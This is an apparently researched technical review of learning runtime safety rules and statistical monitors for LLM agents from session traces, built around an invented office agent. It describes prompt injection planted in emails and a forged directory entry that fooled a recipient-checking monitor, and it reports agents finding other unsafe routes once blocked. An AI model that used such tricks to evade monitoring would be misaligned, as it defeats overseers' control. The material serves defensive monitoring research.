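# Learning runtime safety rules for autonomous agents in batches or continuously, and detecting when the rules no longer fit

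## Runtime safety rules and the records they are learned from

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses actions and carries them out through software tools or a body such as a robot arm. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions. A runtime safety rule is a condition that separate software checks while the agent works, paired with a response if the agent breaks it, which may be to block the action, pause the session, warn, or ask a person. People write many such rules by hand. Other rules, or the numbers in them, are learned from records of what the agent did earlier. Learning saves labour and can fit a rule closely to one agent, but the result can be no better than the records, which may be few, out of date, or missing what the rule is about.

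### Sessions, traces and checks

The running example is an invented office agent that can search a mailbox, read customer records, ask a manager for approval and send email. Suppose a clerk tells it to send an insurer the figures for one claim. The LLM picks an action, such as searching the mailbox for the claim number, and the tool returns a result. The LLM uses that result to pick the next action, and repeats this process until it declares the task finished. These steps make up one session. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) represents a session as a chain of states joined by actions, in which each new state reflects what the agent observed after its last action.

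The trace is the time-ordered record of the session. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include in it the instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and final response. They point out that a correct final answer does not show whether the tool calls behind it were justified. For example, the invented office agent may send the insurer the right figures but also attach the customer's whole file.

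Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) use a more compact format in *Agent-Sentry*, a defence against attackers who hide instructions in content that an agent reads. Their trace lists the user's prompt, then each tool call with the tool's name, arguments and result. It also records where each argument's value came from (the prompt or an earlier call) and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. In the office example, this distinguishes an address that the clerk typed from one that the agent found in the body of an incoming email. Sequeira and colleagues do not fully trust these origins because the agent reports them itself.

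AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about such sessions. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In Wang and colleagues' introductory example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer that the agent is about to make, the check is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. The check describes the dangerous case, so the agent violates the rule when the trigger occurs and every predicate in the check is true. A predicate is a function that returns true or false from the user's instruction and the session so far. The software can respond to a violation in four ways: stop the session, leave the decision to the user, run a predefined action, or return the violation to the LLM so that it plans a different step.

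The software can run its checks before an action, after a result, or at the end of the task. Only a check before the action is of much use for something irreversible, such as sending an email. Evaluating the predicates took one to three milliseconds on average, while agent runs took roughly 10 to 25 seconds. With hand-written rules, a household agent completed none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%.

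That is a good result for single actions, but blocking an unsafe action does not make the whole task safe. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on LLM agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of those studies, blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that no one has yet replicated this finding.

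### What can be learned from traces

Many hand-written rules contain values that could be learned from data. One driving rule in AgentSpec applies when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, and one code rule applies when a program contacts a website outside a given list. Wang and colleagues set the distance and the list by hand. A learning procedure would estimate the distance, or compile the list, from traces.

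The simplest learned rule is a numerical limit. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) collected 60 benign sessions from each of two applications during a trial period and grouped similar tool calls. For each numeric attribute in a group, the permitted range runs from the smallest to the largest observed value, and a later call outside that range breaks the rule. For one file-reading tool, the learned policy permits at most 9,318 input tokens (the word fragments that an LLM processes).

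A list of allowed values works similarly for values with no natural order, such as email addresses or account numbers. If a first check leaves it unclear whether an action is legitimate, Agent-Sentry allows the action if its sensitive arguments are on a list of known values and come from a trusted source. An unknown value goes to an LLM for a further check. Abaev and colleagues generalise from individual strings to text patterns, such as one that matches any text file in certain folders, because no log will contain every legitimate file name.

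Other rules concern the order of actions. AgentGuardian draws a graph with an arrow from tool A to tool B if B directly followed A in at least one benign session, and it forbids paths that do not appear in the graph. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) likewise extracts small finite-state machines (diagrams of permitted next steps) from positive examples alone. The weakness of using only positive examples is that they cannot show why a step is missing. If the invented office agent has never searched the mailbox after sending an email, doing so may be dangerous, or no clerk may have needed it so far.

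The last kind of content is a probability of reaching an unsafe state, which a monitor can use to intervene before anything has gone wrong. *ProbGuard* (2025), for example, uses stored traces to estimate how likely a session is to move from each state to every other.

### Requirements and behaviour models

AgentGuardian's learned policy for the file-reading tool also permits its use only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times of day in the trial data. These limits reflect the working hours of the people who produced the traces. The policy therefore forbids reading a file at nine in the evening, although nobody decided that doing so is unsafe.

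"Rule" here can mean either a requirement or a behaviour model. People set requirements, which state what the agent must or must not do. "Never send customer data outside without approval" is a requirement, even if the agent breaks it every day. A behaviour model describes what the agent usually does, such as "Sessions usually send at most two external emails", and is true or false depending on the traces. A monitor may use this model to flag unusual sessions for review, but sending a third email is not harmful in itself.

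The distinction matters most when behaviour changes. Suppose the example office agent takes over correspondence with outside suppliers, and a normal session now sends five external emails. The old model is wrong, and its limit of two will block legitimate work, so the limit should be re-estimated. Now suppose the agent has also begun to paste customer data into those emails. A model fitted to the new traces will correctly describe the leaks as normal, because they are now common. If the requirement were also learned from those traces, it would permit the leaks. Requirements do change for good reasons, such as a new contract that lets a supplier see certain data, but someone with the authority to change them does so, and not because the behaviour has become frequent.

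*ActGov* (2026) builds this separation into its update procedure. An LLM proposes revised rules, using benign traces to find rules that are too strict and observed attacks to find missing conditions. The revised rules take effect only if a solver proves that, under them, no record in the system's finite space of records would violate security conditions fixed in advance. This guarantee covers only the records. An LLM also translates each real situation into a record, so a correct rule can still allow an unsafe action if the translation is wrong.

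How often the learned part changes is a separate choice. Batch learning estimates the rules once from a fixed set of stored traces and leaves them unchanged until the next rebuild. Incremental learning updates the current rules or their parameters (the values inside a rule that come from data) with each new observation or small group of observations. AgentGuardian is a batch method, although it allows for periodic updates. *VEPA* (2026) contrasts mining rules from a fixed offline log with its own policy, which evolves online, and notes that every online update has to weigh repairing a new failure against preserving behaviour that the old rules handled correctly.

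### Errors and labels

A rule can produce a false positive, flagging a safe action or session as unsafe, or a false negative, missing an unsafe one. When Wang and colleagues had an LLM write rules for the household agent, the rules produced both kinds of error. Given a vague instruction to avoid harmful pouring, the LLM wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another rule, meant to keep unsuitable objects off the stove, allowed a kettle full of wine. In AgentGuardian, the learned policies missed 2 of 20 deliberate violations and rejected 8 of 80 benign sessions. With only 20 violations, one more miss would have raised the miss rate from 10% to 15%.

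Counting a rule's errors requires labeling each session safe or unsafe independently of the rule. Benchmark designers can do this because they planted the attack and can check whether it succeeded. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during the trial period, so they treat every trial session as safe, apart from rare inputs that a frequency threshold or a manual review may remove. The remaining source of labels is human inspection, which is not always clear-cut. In one risk category of the AgentSpec tests, the rules flagged 24 programs for unsafe handling of stored data, but the researchers inspected them, found all 24 harmless and let them through.

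When an agent is in daily use, no benchmark designer labels its sessions as safe or unsafe. If the invented office agent sends a customer's file to the wrong company, the session is labeled "unsafe" when the customer complains or an auditor reads the log, perhaps months later. If the recipient deletes the email unread, the session may never get that label. Blocking an email prevents the consequences that could have shown whether it was harmless. In practice, "safe" often means only that nobody has reported harm so far, and people have had the least time to discover harm in recent sessions.

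### The office agent's two learned rules

People have set one requirement for the invented office agent: no customer data may leave the company without prior approval for that recipient. Software cannot check this perfectly, because it would have to recognise customer data in free text, and an LLM can paraphrase a record so that no filter detects it. The company therefore adds two learned rules as indirect protection.

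The first is a limit k on external emails per session. Before each external email, the software counts those already sent. If the new one would bring the total above k, the software pauses the session and asks the clerk. With k = 2, it does this before the third external email.

The second uses the probability p that a session which reads a customer record ends in an unapproved disclosure. Once the agent has opened a record, the software compares p with a tolerance, say 1 in 100. If p is higher, a person must confirm every external email for the rest of the session. The value of p comes from data, but the company sets the tolerance as part of the requirement, based on how much risk it will accept.

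Learning k only requires counting emails in the trace, while learning p requires labels showing which sessions ended in a disclosure. Suppose 400 stored sessions read a customer record and the company knows of 4 unapproved disclosures among them. The estimate is then 4/400, or 1%, which equals the tolerance. If the company doesn't know about half of the disclosures, the true share is 2%, and the software is leaving out confirmations that the company wanted.

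### What the trace leaves out

Even a perfect label does not help if the trace lacks the facts that a rule refers to. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured the extent of this problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Without running any agents, they replayed recorded sessions from existing security benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks logs against logical formulas about past events. The main results come from AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other content, and STAC, whose 483 attacks combine tool calls that look harmless individually.

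The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring a risky action to have an approval earlier in the trace. The risky actions were destructive actions, the removal of protections, payments, data exports, and changes to devices or settings. On the AgentDojo sessions of one model, GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) but also 36 of 123 benign sessions (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%). On STAC, they flagged the final harmful step in 347 of 483 chains (71.8%).

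The rules reached these respectable detection rates by flagging types of action rather than by checking the session's history. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo sessions contains an explicit approval, so the condition "no earlier approval" was always true and the rules flagged every payment and every export. Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. Better analysis of the logs would not find any approvals, because each AgentDojo session has only one user message, at the start, and the user has no later turn in which to approve an action. Users do speak again in STAC, but only 3 of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step.

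Approvals are not hard to record in general. The same researchers examined 1,980 sessions from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to get confirmation before it changes anything. The user gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of the sessions. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so researchers cannot use it to measure how well a rule detects attacks.

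Using only AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues then varied how much of the trace the rules could use:

| What the rule can use | Successful attacks flagged | Benign sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Also the recipient, compared with earlier account data | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Also approvals | cannot be evaluated | cannot be evaluated |
| Also times and system states | cannot be evaluated | cannot be evaluated |

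Knowing the recipient nearly halves the false alarms but somewhat reduces detection. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 benign sessions, but the direction of the effect is well supported. Across 700 benign banking sessions from all the models in the release, the additional field removed 75 alarms, and the rule is built so that the field cannot add any. The last two rows are empty because the banking traces contain no approvals or timestamps. A limit on working hours like the one in AgentGuardian therefore could not be learned from such records or checked against them.

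A field may be present in the trace but contain false information. The recipient rule trusts a payee account that has appeared earlier in the trace, and an attacker can write into the trace through content the agent reads. One planted line formatted as a directory entry made the attacker's account look familiar in 94% of the banking sessions that the rule had flagged. When the researchers accepted only accounts returned by a lookup the agent itself had issued, the figure fell to zero, with no change in detection or false alarms. The result covers only the attacks they tried, and an attacker who controls the queried tool would still get past the rule. Few systems seem to protect the log itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few that report tamper-evident traces.

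For the limit k, the invented office agent's log must therefore record the recipient of every email and include a reliable way to tell inside addresses from outside ones. For the probability p, it must also record each approval, the recipient it was given for, and whether it came before the email. Otherwise, approved and unapproved disclosures look the same in the log.

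## Learning rules in one pass from stored traces

If a log contains the fields that a rule needs, software can turn the log into a risk estimate in a single pass. The software reduces each recorded situation to one of a few states, counts how often the agent moved from each state to the next, and uses the counts to calculate how likely a session is to end badly. *ProbGuard* carries out all these steps and tests the method on a simulated household agent and a simulated car.

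### States and transition counts

In one household example, a lit stove may stay unattended for at most 10 minutes, so an agent that goes to another room has to be back by then. Experts choose the relevant predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each moment of a trace becomes a row of three true-or-false values, so there are at most 2³ = 8 states. This mapping is a state abstraction, and it discards everything else, such as what is in the pot. The experts also mark the unsafe state and exclude impossible transitions, such as a car reaching its destination after it has collided.

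The software then counts the transitions between states. In the stove example, 184 recorded steps begin with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, and 31 of them lead to the state with the stove on, so the estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%. A table of these probabilities, with one row per state, is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state.

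Plain fractions give a probability of zero to any transition that the log happens to lack. ProbGuard's remedy is to add a small constant α to the count of every possible transition:

P(j | i) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i · α)

Here n_ij is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of observed transitions out of i, and k_i is the number of transitions out of i that the experts consider possible. The developers set α to 1. Impossible transitions keep a probability of zero.

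Suppose, for illustration, that three transitions are possible from the stove-off state and that the log contains only two of them:

| Next state | Count | Plain fraction | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on | 31 | 16.85% | 32/187 = 17.11% |
| No change | 153 | 83.15% | 154/187 = 82.35% |
| Possible but never observed | 0 | 0% | 1/187 = 0.53% |

With 184 observations, the correction is small. But in a state that also has three possible transitions and that the agent left only twice, an unobserved transition would get a probability of 1/5, or 20%. If that transition leads to the unsafe state, the monitor will report a considerable risk that comes entirely from the formula.

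### From probabilities to an intervention

A model checker, a program that computes properties of such chains, then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state. This probability is zero for the unsafe state. For any other state, it is the average of the next states' probabilities of staying safe, weighted by the transition probabilities.

Unlike a single overall rate, this risk estimate can change during a session. The invented office agent's 400 stored sessions with a customer record include 4 unapproved disclosures. Suppose all 4 come from the 40 sessions in which the agent drafted an email to an outside address without a recorded approval. When the agent has just opened the record, the risk is 40/400 × 4/40, or 1%. Once the draft exists, the risk is 4/40, or 10%. The software would therefore let the session continue at first and ask for confirmation at the draft.

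*ProbGuard* compares the probability of staying safe with a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. In one example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86, which is below the θ of 0.9, so the software adds an alert to the LLM's prompt with the rule, the current state and the transition that creates the risk. The LLM may still ignore the alert. In a stricter mode, the software halts the session. Because the chain does not change after learning, the software can calculate all the probabilities in advance and look them up in less than 50 milliseconds, even with 32 states.

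For requirements with deadlines, the developers also add a countdown to the state. A traffic rule may require a car facing a yellow light at a stop line to stop within 10 seconds, but without the countdown, the state does not include the time left. If the countdown runs out before the car stops, the session enters a violation state, which the model checker can treat like any other unsafe state.

### What the warnings cost

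For the driving tests, the developers used Apollo, a driving system built from neural networks and hand-written logic rather than an LLM. They learned each chain from 30 traces, using plain fractions instead of smoothing. They measured the average warning time in seven scenarios that end in a traffic violation or a collision, and the false positives on safe traces from six scenarios.

| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False-positive rate on safe traces |
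|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

The monitor warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms and gave between 6 and 16 seconds of warning in four of the seven scenarios. In the other three, it gave less than one second, which leaves a car little time to react. The warnings were longest at a threshold of 0.7, but there the monitor also flagged every safe trace, so the 38.66 seconds of warning is weak evidence that it can predict violations.

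The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the developers again used 30 traces per task, far fewer than their own analysis requires for a formal guarantee. Here the cost appears in unfinished tasks:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
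| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Re-prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting at 0.9 almost eliminates unsafe outcomes, but it reduces completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Re-prompting looks like the better use of the same prediction, because it produced fewer unsafe outcomes and more completed tasks than halting at 0.5. Whether a 14% rate of unsafe outcomes is acceptable depends on the harm. It would be far too high if the harm were an office agent sending customer data to strangers.

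### Putting the history into the state

Whether an email leaks data can depend on what the agent read ten steps earlier. A Markov chain predicts the next state from the present state alone, so the present state has to record any history that matters. In *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026), each state therefore records the most sensitive data the agent has accessed and the most powerful type of tool it has used so far, and whether its actions can be undone. The first two can only rise during a session. Twelve hand-written rules reduce the 60 combinations to five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

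Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 invented tasks in a simulated environment, about nine times per task, which gave 357 traces. The tasks fell into four categories: data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. They learned a separate chain for each category from 285 traces and tested the monitor on the other 72. It flagged 36 of 38 violating sessions (94.7%, 95% interval 83% to 99%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It also flagged 4 of 34 safe sessions (11.8%, interval 5% to 27%). An LLM that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe sessions.

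The task category alone predicts most of the outcomes, which makes these figures less impressive. All 100 research and communication sessions ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling sessions, but only 6 of the 157 technical ones did. A monitor that flagged every session in the first two categories, without looking at any action, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and flag 20 of the 171 safe sessions (11.7%). These rates cover all 357 traces rather than the test set, but they are almost the same as the chain's. The chain may still help to time an intervention, since it can wait until the agent has touched sensitive data.

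The labels are also doubtful. A session counts as a violation if the agent has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible. The software that checks these conditions cannot read emails, so it treats a properly anonymised summary as a leak. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

Their results also depend heavily on the choice of states. When they pooled all four categories into one chain, sessions at the "mild" level had a 46.3% chance of a violation within five steps, while sessions at the higher "critical" level had only a 29.5% chance. The pooled chain mixed mild states from risky communication tasks with critical states from all kinds of work. Using a separate chain for each category removed the reversal. They also found that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs unsupervised, but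 this follows from their model having no state for a finished task, so every session continues until a violation occurs.

A statistical test rejected the assumption that the next state depends only on the present risk level. Adding the previous level raised the accuracy of next-state prediction from 75.3% to 81.6%, but did not change the violations detected or the false positives. The simpler chain, which uses only the present level, was therefore good enough for detecting violations in this case.

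### Ranges instead of single probabilities

ProbGuard and SAFETYDRIFT both compare a single estimated probability with the threshold, regardless of how many observations the estimate rests on. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each transition a range of probabilities. Its monitor reports the highest risk compatible with all the ranges, so it errs towards caution where data are scarce.

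Each range starts almost as wide as possible and narrows as observations arrive. In the simplest case, the method treats the starting range as if it came from a few earlier observations and averages it with the new counts. For example, a starting range of 1% to 99% might have the weight of 10 observations. If 1 of 5 visits to a state led to a certain next state, the new lower bound is (10 × 0.01 + 1)/15 and the new upper bound is (10 × 0.99 + 1)/15, or 7% to 73%. With 20 of 100 visits, the observed fraction is still 20%, but the range is 18% to 27%. When new data fall outside the old range, the method gives the old range less weight.

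Their models also allow for a monitor that cannot observe the true state. A landing aircraft, for example, has only noisy camera readings of the vehicles on the runway. For this case they use a hidden Markov model, in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities and the monitor infers the likely states from the observations.

Skurka and colleagues tested this on simulated landings, two robots avoiding each other, and the board game snakes and ladders, with 200 to 500 test traces per model and ten repetitions. They knew the true probabilities, so they could compare each monitor with the best possible one. In a typical robot test, models with single probabilities underestimated the risk on almost half the traces, usually only slightly, while the range-based monitor almost always overestimated it. In another test, built around very rare situations, the single-probability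 models sometimes rated a high risk as low.

These simulations provide good evidence for caution, but they contain no LLM agents, and the learner knows all the states and possible transitions in advance. On the largest models, every method's results were far from those of the best possible monitor. The full method also requests new sessions in areas where the ranges are still wide, which is easy in a simulator. A company with only a stored log can calculate the ranges but can't request new sessions to narrow them.

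### Learning the states from the log

People defined the states in all of these systems. State-merging methods infer them from the traces instead. ALERGIA (1994) is one of the first such methods and is still in use, including in *FlexFringe* (2022), a toolkit for learning state-based models. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) extended ALERGIA to systems that respond to inputs.

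The algorithm first arranges the traces in a tree. Sessions that begin with the same steps share a branch until they diverge, and each node records how many sessions passed through it and what they did next. At this stage every different history has its own node. The algorithm then compares pairs of nodes and merges two if their continuations look alike, on the assumption that both represent the same underlying state. For a continuation that follows f₁ of n₁ visits to one node and f₂ of n₂ visits to the other, the test is:

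|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε))

The parameter ε limits the chance of keeping two nodes apart when they represent the same state. Both the nodes and their successors must pass this test for every continuation.

Suppose the office agent's next action is an external email in 30 of 100 sessions with a recorded approval and in 10 of 100 sessions without one. With ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.27. The difference is 0.20, so this test would allow a merge, and the learned model could lose the distinction between approved and unapproved sessions. With 1,000 sessions of each kind and the same rates, the right-hand side falls to 0.09 and the nodes stay separate. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) shows how to build known facts into the merging. A company could use this to forbid any merge between approved and unapproved sessions.

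*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) applied ALERGIA to an LLM agent that looks for security holes in computers. An LLM first sorted the agent's commands and their outputs into categories, and ALERGIA then learned a chain from 20 runs per machine. Unlike ProbGuard's fixed predicates, ALERGIA can keep two situations with the same label apart when their futures differ. But 20 runs are too few to detect any but large differences. By the formula above, again with ε = 0.05, even two nodes that all 20 runs pass through would have to differ by more than 60 percentage points to stay apart.

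*Automata from Agent Traces* uses a much simpler criterion, merging all nodes that follow the same action. This needs no statistical test and gives one state per type of action plus a starting state. Because each state reflects only the last action, the model keeps no record of an approval once the agent does anything else. This makes it unsuitable for a requirement about approvals, though it may be harmless for predicting the next step.

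No merging method can recover a distinction that doesn't show up in the log. Mao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated slot machine. The middle reel had two kinds of bar symbol that looked identical but changed the odds on the other reels. When the first two reels showed bars, the chance of a third was 30% with one kind and 5% with the other. The learned models gave 3% to 7% in every case, which was roughly the average and mostly reflected the more common kind, so they missed the situation in which the chance was high. Some of the logs held more than 180,000 games, and a longer one would not have helped. Skurka and colleagues saw a related failure in snakes and ladders. When they withheld some variables, even the range-based monitor underestimated some risks, and its theoretical guarantee no longer applied.

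### What a fixed log allows

A stored log lets a company test a rule before the rule can block anything. The company learns the rule from one part of the log and measures its errors on the rest, as Dhodapkar and Pishori did. *Automata from Agent Traces* held back a fifth of the sessions in each of twelve datasets, and its models could follow nearly all the steps in those sessions. In the datasets where the paper checked, the models also rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the sequences made by shuffling real ones, so they were not accepting everything. On the dataset with the best result, a score based on the learned states ranked a failing session above a successful one 94% of the time.

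Rebuilding a model from the same log and settings also gives the same model every time, so an auditor can reproduce a disputed rule. The twelve models have between 7 and 43 states, few enough for a person to read. A reviewer can check the sessions behind a risk estimate. If the office agent's 10% risk is based on four disclosures and the reviewer finds that a manager approved two of them by telephone, the estimate drops to 5%. Systems such as *AutoSpec* (2026) depend on this kind of labelled record because they refine rules from traces marked safe or unsafe.

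### Where the log misleads

Held-out tests cannot reveal a bias present throughout the log, because the test sessions share it. SAFETYDRIFT has about nine runs of each task, so most of the 72 test sessions probably repeat tasks from the training set. They show how the monitor handles another run of a familiar task, but not how it would handle a new task.

The results also depend on how common violations are in the sessions. Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote tasks that offered opportunities for leaks, and 52% of their sessions ended in a violation. Suppose the true figure in an office is 1% and the monitor keeps its detection and false-positive rates. Among 10,000 sessions, it would correctly flag about 95 of the 100 violations and wrongly flag about 1,170 of the 9,900 safe sessions, so only about 1 alarm in 13 would be genuine. The learned probabilities would also be too high, because they come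 from the same riskier sessions. *ProbGuard* has a similar weakness because it samples the agent's inputs uniformly by default, but it recommends adapting the sampling if the real distribution is known.

Rare harms cause the opposite error. If the office agent has never sent a customer file to a journalist, the risk estimated from plain fractions is zero. Smoothing makes the estimate positive only if an expert has listed that transition as possible, and the value then depends on α and the number of visits. A wide range at least shows that there is too little data to determine the risk.

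Even a good log describes the agent only as it was when the log was recorded. If the company replaces the LLM or gives the office agent a new tool, the chain's probabilities still describe the old agent. ProbGuard collects its traces before deployment and does not update them while it monitors. The ProbGuard paper lists online updates as future work.

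## How many observations a learned rule needs

The invented office agent has two learned rules, one that uses a maximum (the limit k on external emails) and one that uses a probability (the risk p of an unapproved disclosure). About 60 sessions can be enough to learn a useful maximum, but estimating a small probability can take thousands. In a model with many states, each state needs enough visits of its own, and a large log can still contain few visits to an important state. The calculations below assume that the company fixes the number of sessions in advance, because checking repeatedly as data arrive produces more false conclusions.

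### Estimating a probability

Suppose that each of n independent sessions has the same unknown probability of ending in a disclosure, and the company uses the observed fraction as its estimate. The estimate will be within ε of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so the formula gives 184.4, which rounds up to 185 sessions. An error of 0.01 requires 18,445 sessions, about a hundred times as many, because the formula divides by the square of the error. Raising the confidence has a much smaller effect. Going from 95% to 99% at an error of 0.1 increases the number only from 185 to 265.

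The formula has to work for every possible probability, so it requires more data than necessary when the true probability is close to zero. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of cases. The office log has 4 known disclosures in 400 sessions, or 1%. With 400 sessions, the formula allows an error of 6.8 percentage points, so the true rate could be as high as 7.8%. The Clopper–Pearson interval is much narrower, from 0.3% to 2.5%. It still includes the company's tolerance of 1%, so the company doesn't know whether the agent is within that tolerance.

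Budde and colleagues also found that many tools for this kind of analysis calculate intervals from a normal approximation, and that these intervals miss the true value more often than they should. The approximation is worst for a harm that has not occurred, because the textbook interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the harm is impossible.

### A harm that has not occurred

If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent sessions contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with an empty record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

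p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 sessions without a disclosure, the true rate could still be as high as about 9.5%. After 300, the limit is about 1%. People who monitor drug safety estimate this limit with a shortcut called the "rule of 3", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as dividing 3 by the number of patients.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients are expected to lose hearing permanently after initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin. If 7 patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a small trial that a treatment is harmless.

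The office's company can plan in the same way. It needs 299 sessions without a disclosure to show that the disclosure rate is below 1 in 100, or 473 sessions if it wants to allow for one disclosure. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, it would need 2,995 sessions without a disclosure. These numbers, too, hold only if the company discovers every disclosure.

### A learned maximum

The company can learn k by setting it to the largest number of external emails in any of n earlier sessions. If the next session is no different in kind from the earlier ones, each of the n + 1 sessions is equally likely to have the highest count. The probability that the next session exceeds k is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). With 30 earlier sessions, that bound is 3.2%.

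This result holds for any distribution of email counts. As *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains, it requires only that the observations be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same sessions is equally likely. Ties, which are common in small counts, make it less likely that the next session sets a new record.

However, 1/(n + 1) is an average over all the logs the company might have collected, and its actual log may contain only quiet sessions. With 19 sessions, the average is 5%, but there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the learned maximum covers less than 95% of future sessions. To reduce this chance to 5%, the company needs 59 sessions, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. This calculation follows from a general result in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) and requires independent sessions. A maximum that covers 99% of sessions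 takes 299, the same number as for an unseen harm at a rate of 1%, because both calculations use the probability that n sessions all miss a group that makes up 1% of sessions.

A rule with both a lower and an upper limit produces more false alarms than a rule with only one. By the formula in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020), the next value falls outside the range of n earlier values with probability 2/(n + 1). AgentGuardian learned such ranges from 60 sessions per application. If every session supplied one value for a range, that range alone would reject 3.3% of later benign sessions, and ten ranges could together reject up to 33%. It is therefore unsurprising that AgentGuardian's policies rejected 10% of benign sessions.

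With more data, a limit set at the largest observed count interrupts fewer legitimate sessions, but it doesn't become safer. If the agent once sent 50 emails by mistake and that session is in the log, the limit k becomes 50. The company can protect against one such session by using the second-largest count, but it then needs 93 sessions instead of 59 for the same coverage.

### Enough visits to every state

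In a Markov chain, the probabilities for leaving a state come only from steps that begin in that state. The office agent drafted an outside email without a recorded approval in only 40 of the 400 sessions, and 4 of those 40 ended in a disclosure. The estimated risk after such a draft is therefore 10%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.8% to 23.7%. If the agent reaches another state in only 1 of every 100 sessions, the company will need about 18,500 sessions to collect 185 visits to it.

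If the company also wants every state's estimates to be accurate at the same time, it has to divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, among the states. For eight states, this raises the requirement from 185 to 289 visits per state. That increase is modest, so the rarest state usually determines how much data the company must collect.

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, proved a related result for a chain observed as one long sequence. The number of steps needed to estimate the chain depends on how often the rarest state occurs and on the spectral gap, which measures how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. They also proved a nearly matching lower bound, so no estimation method can avoid this dependence.

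The overall risk of a session is an exception. If the learner uses plain fractions, the chain's estimate of risk at the start of a session is exactly the fraction of traces that ended badly, so 185 traces are enough however many states the chain has. In the office example, the risk is 40/400 × 4/40, and the 40s cancel to leave 4/400. A theorem that *ProbGuard* relies on extends this result to chains with loops.

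But a monitor that intervenes during a session also needs an estimate of the risk in the current state. When the office agent has drafted the email, the software looks up the 10% estimate, which comes from 40 visits. A guarantee for the start of the session does not cover that estimate.

### How small errors grow

Even if every transition probability is estimated accurately, the risk calculated from them can be badly wrong. Suppose the office agent has drafted an email and keeps checking the mailbox for a manager's approval. At each check, there is a 0.1% chance that the approval has arrived and a 0.1% chance that the agent sends the email without it. Otherwise, the agent keeps waiting. Since these two outcomes are equally likely, the risk of an unapproved email is 50%.

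If the learned chain has 0.15% for the approval and 0.05% for the unapproved email, both values are wrong by only 0.05 percentage points, but the calculated risk is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. The error in the risk is 500 times as large because the agent passes through the same state so many times.

Counting visits would not have revealed the problem, because only about 20 of 10,000 such checks would end the wait, and the risk depends entirely on how those 20 ended. If 10 ended in an unapproved email, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the risk runs from 27% to 73%.

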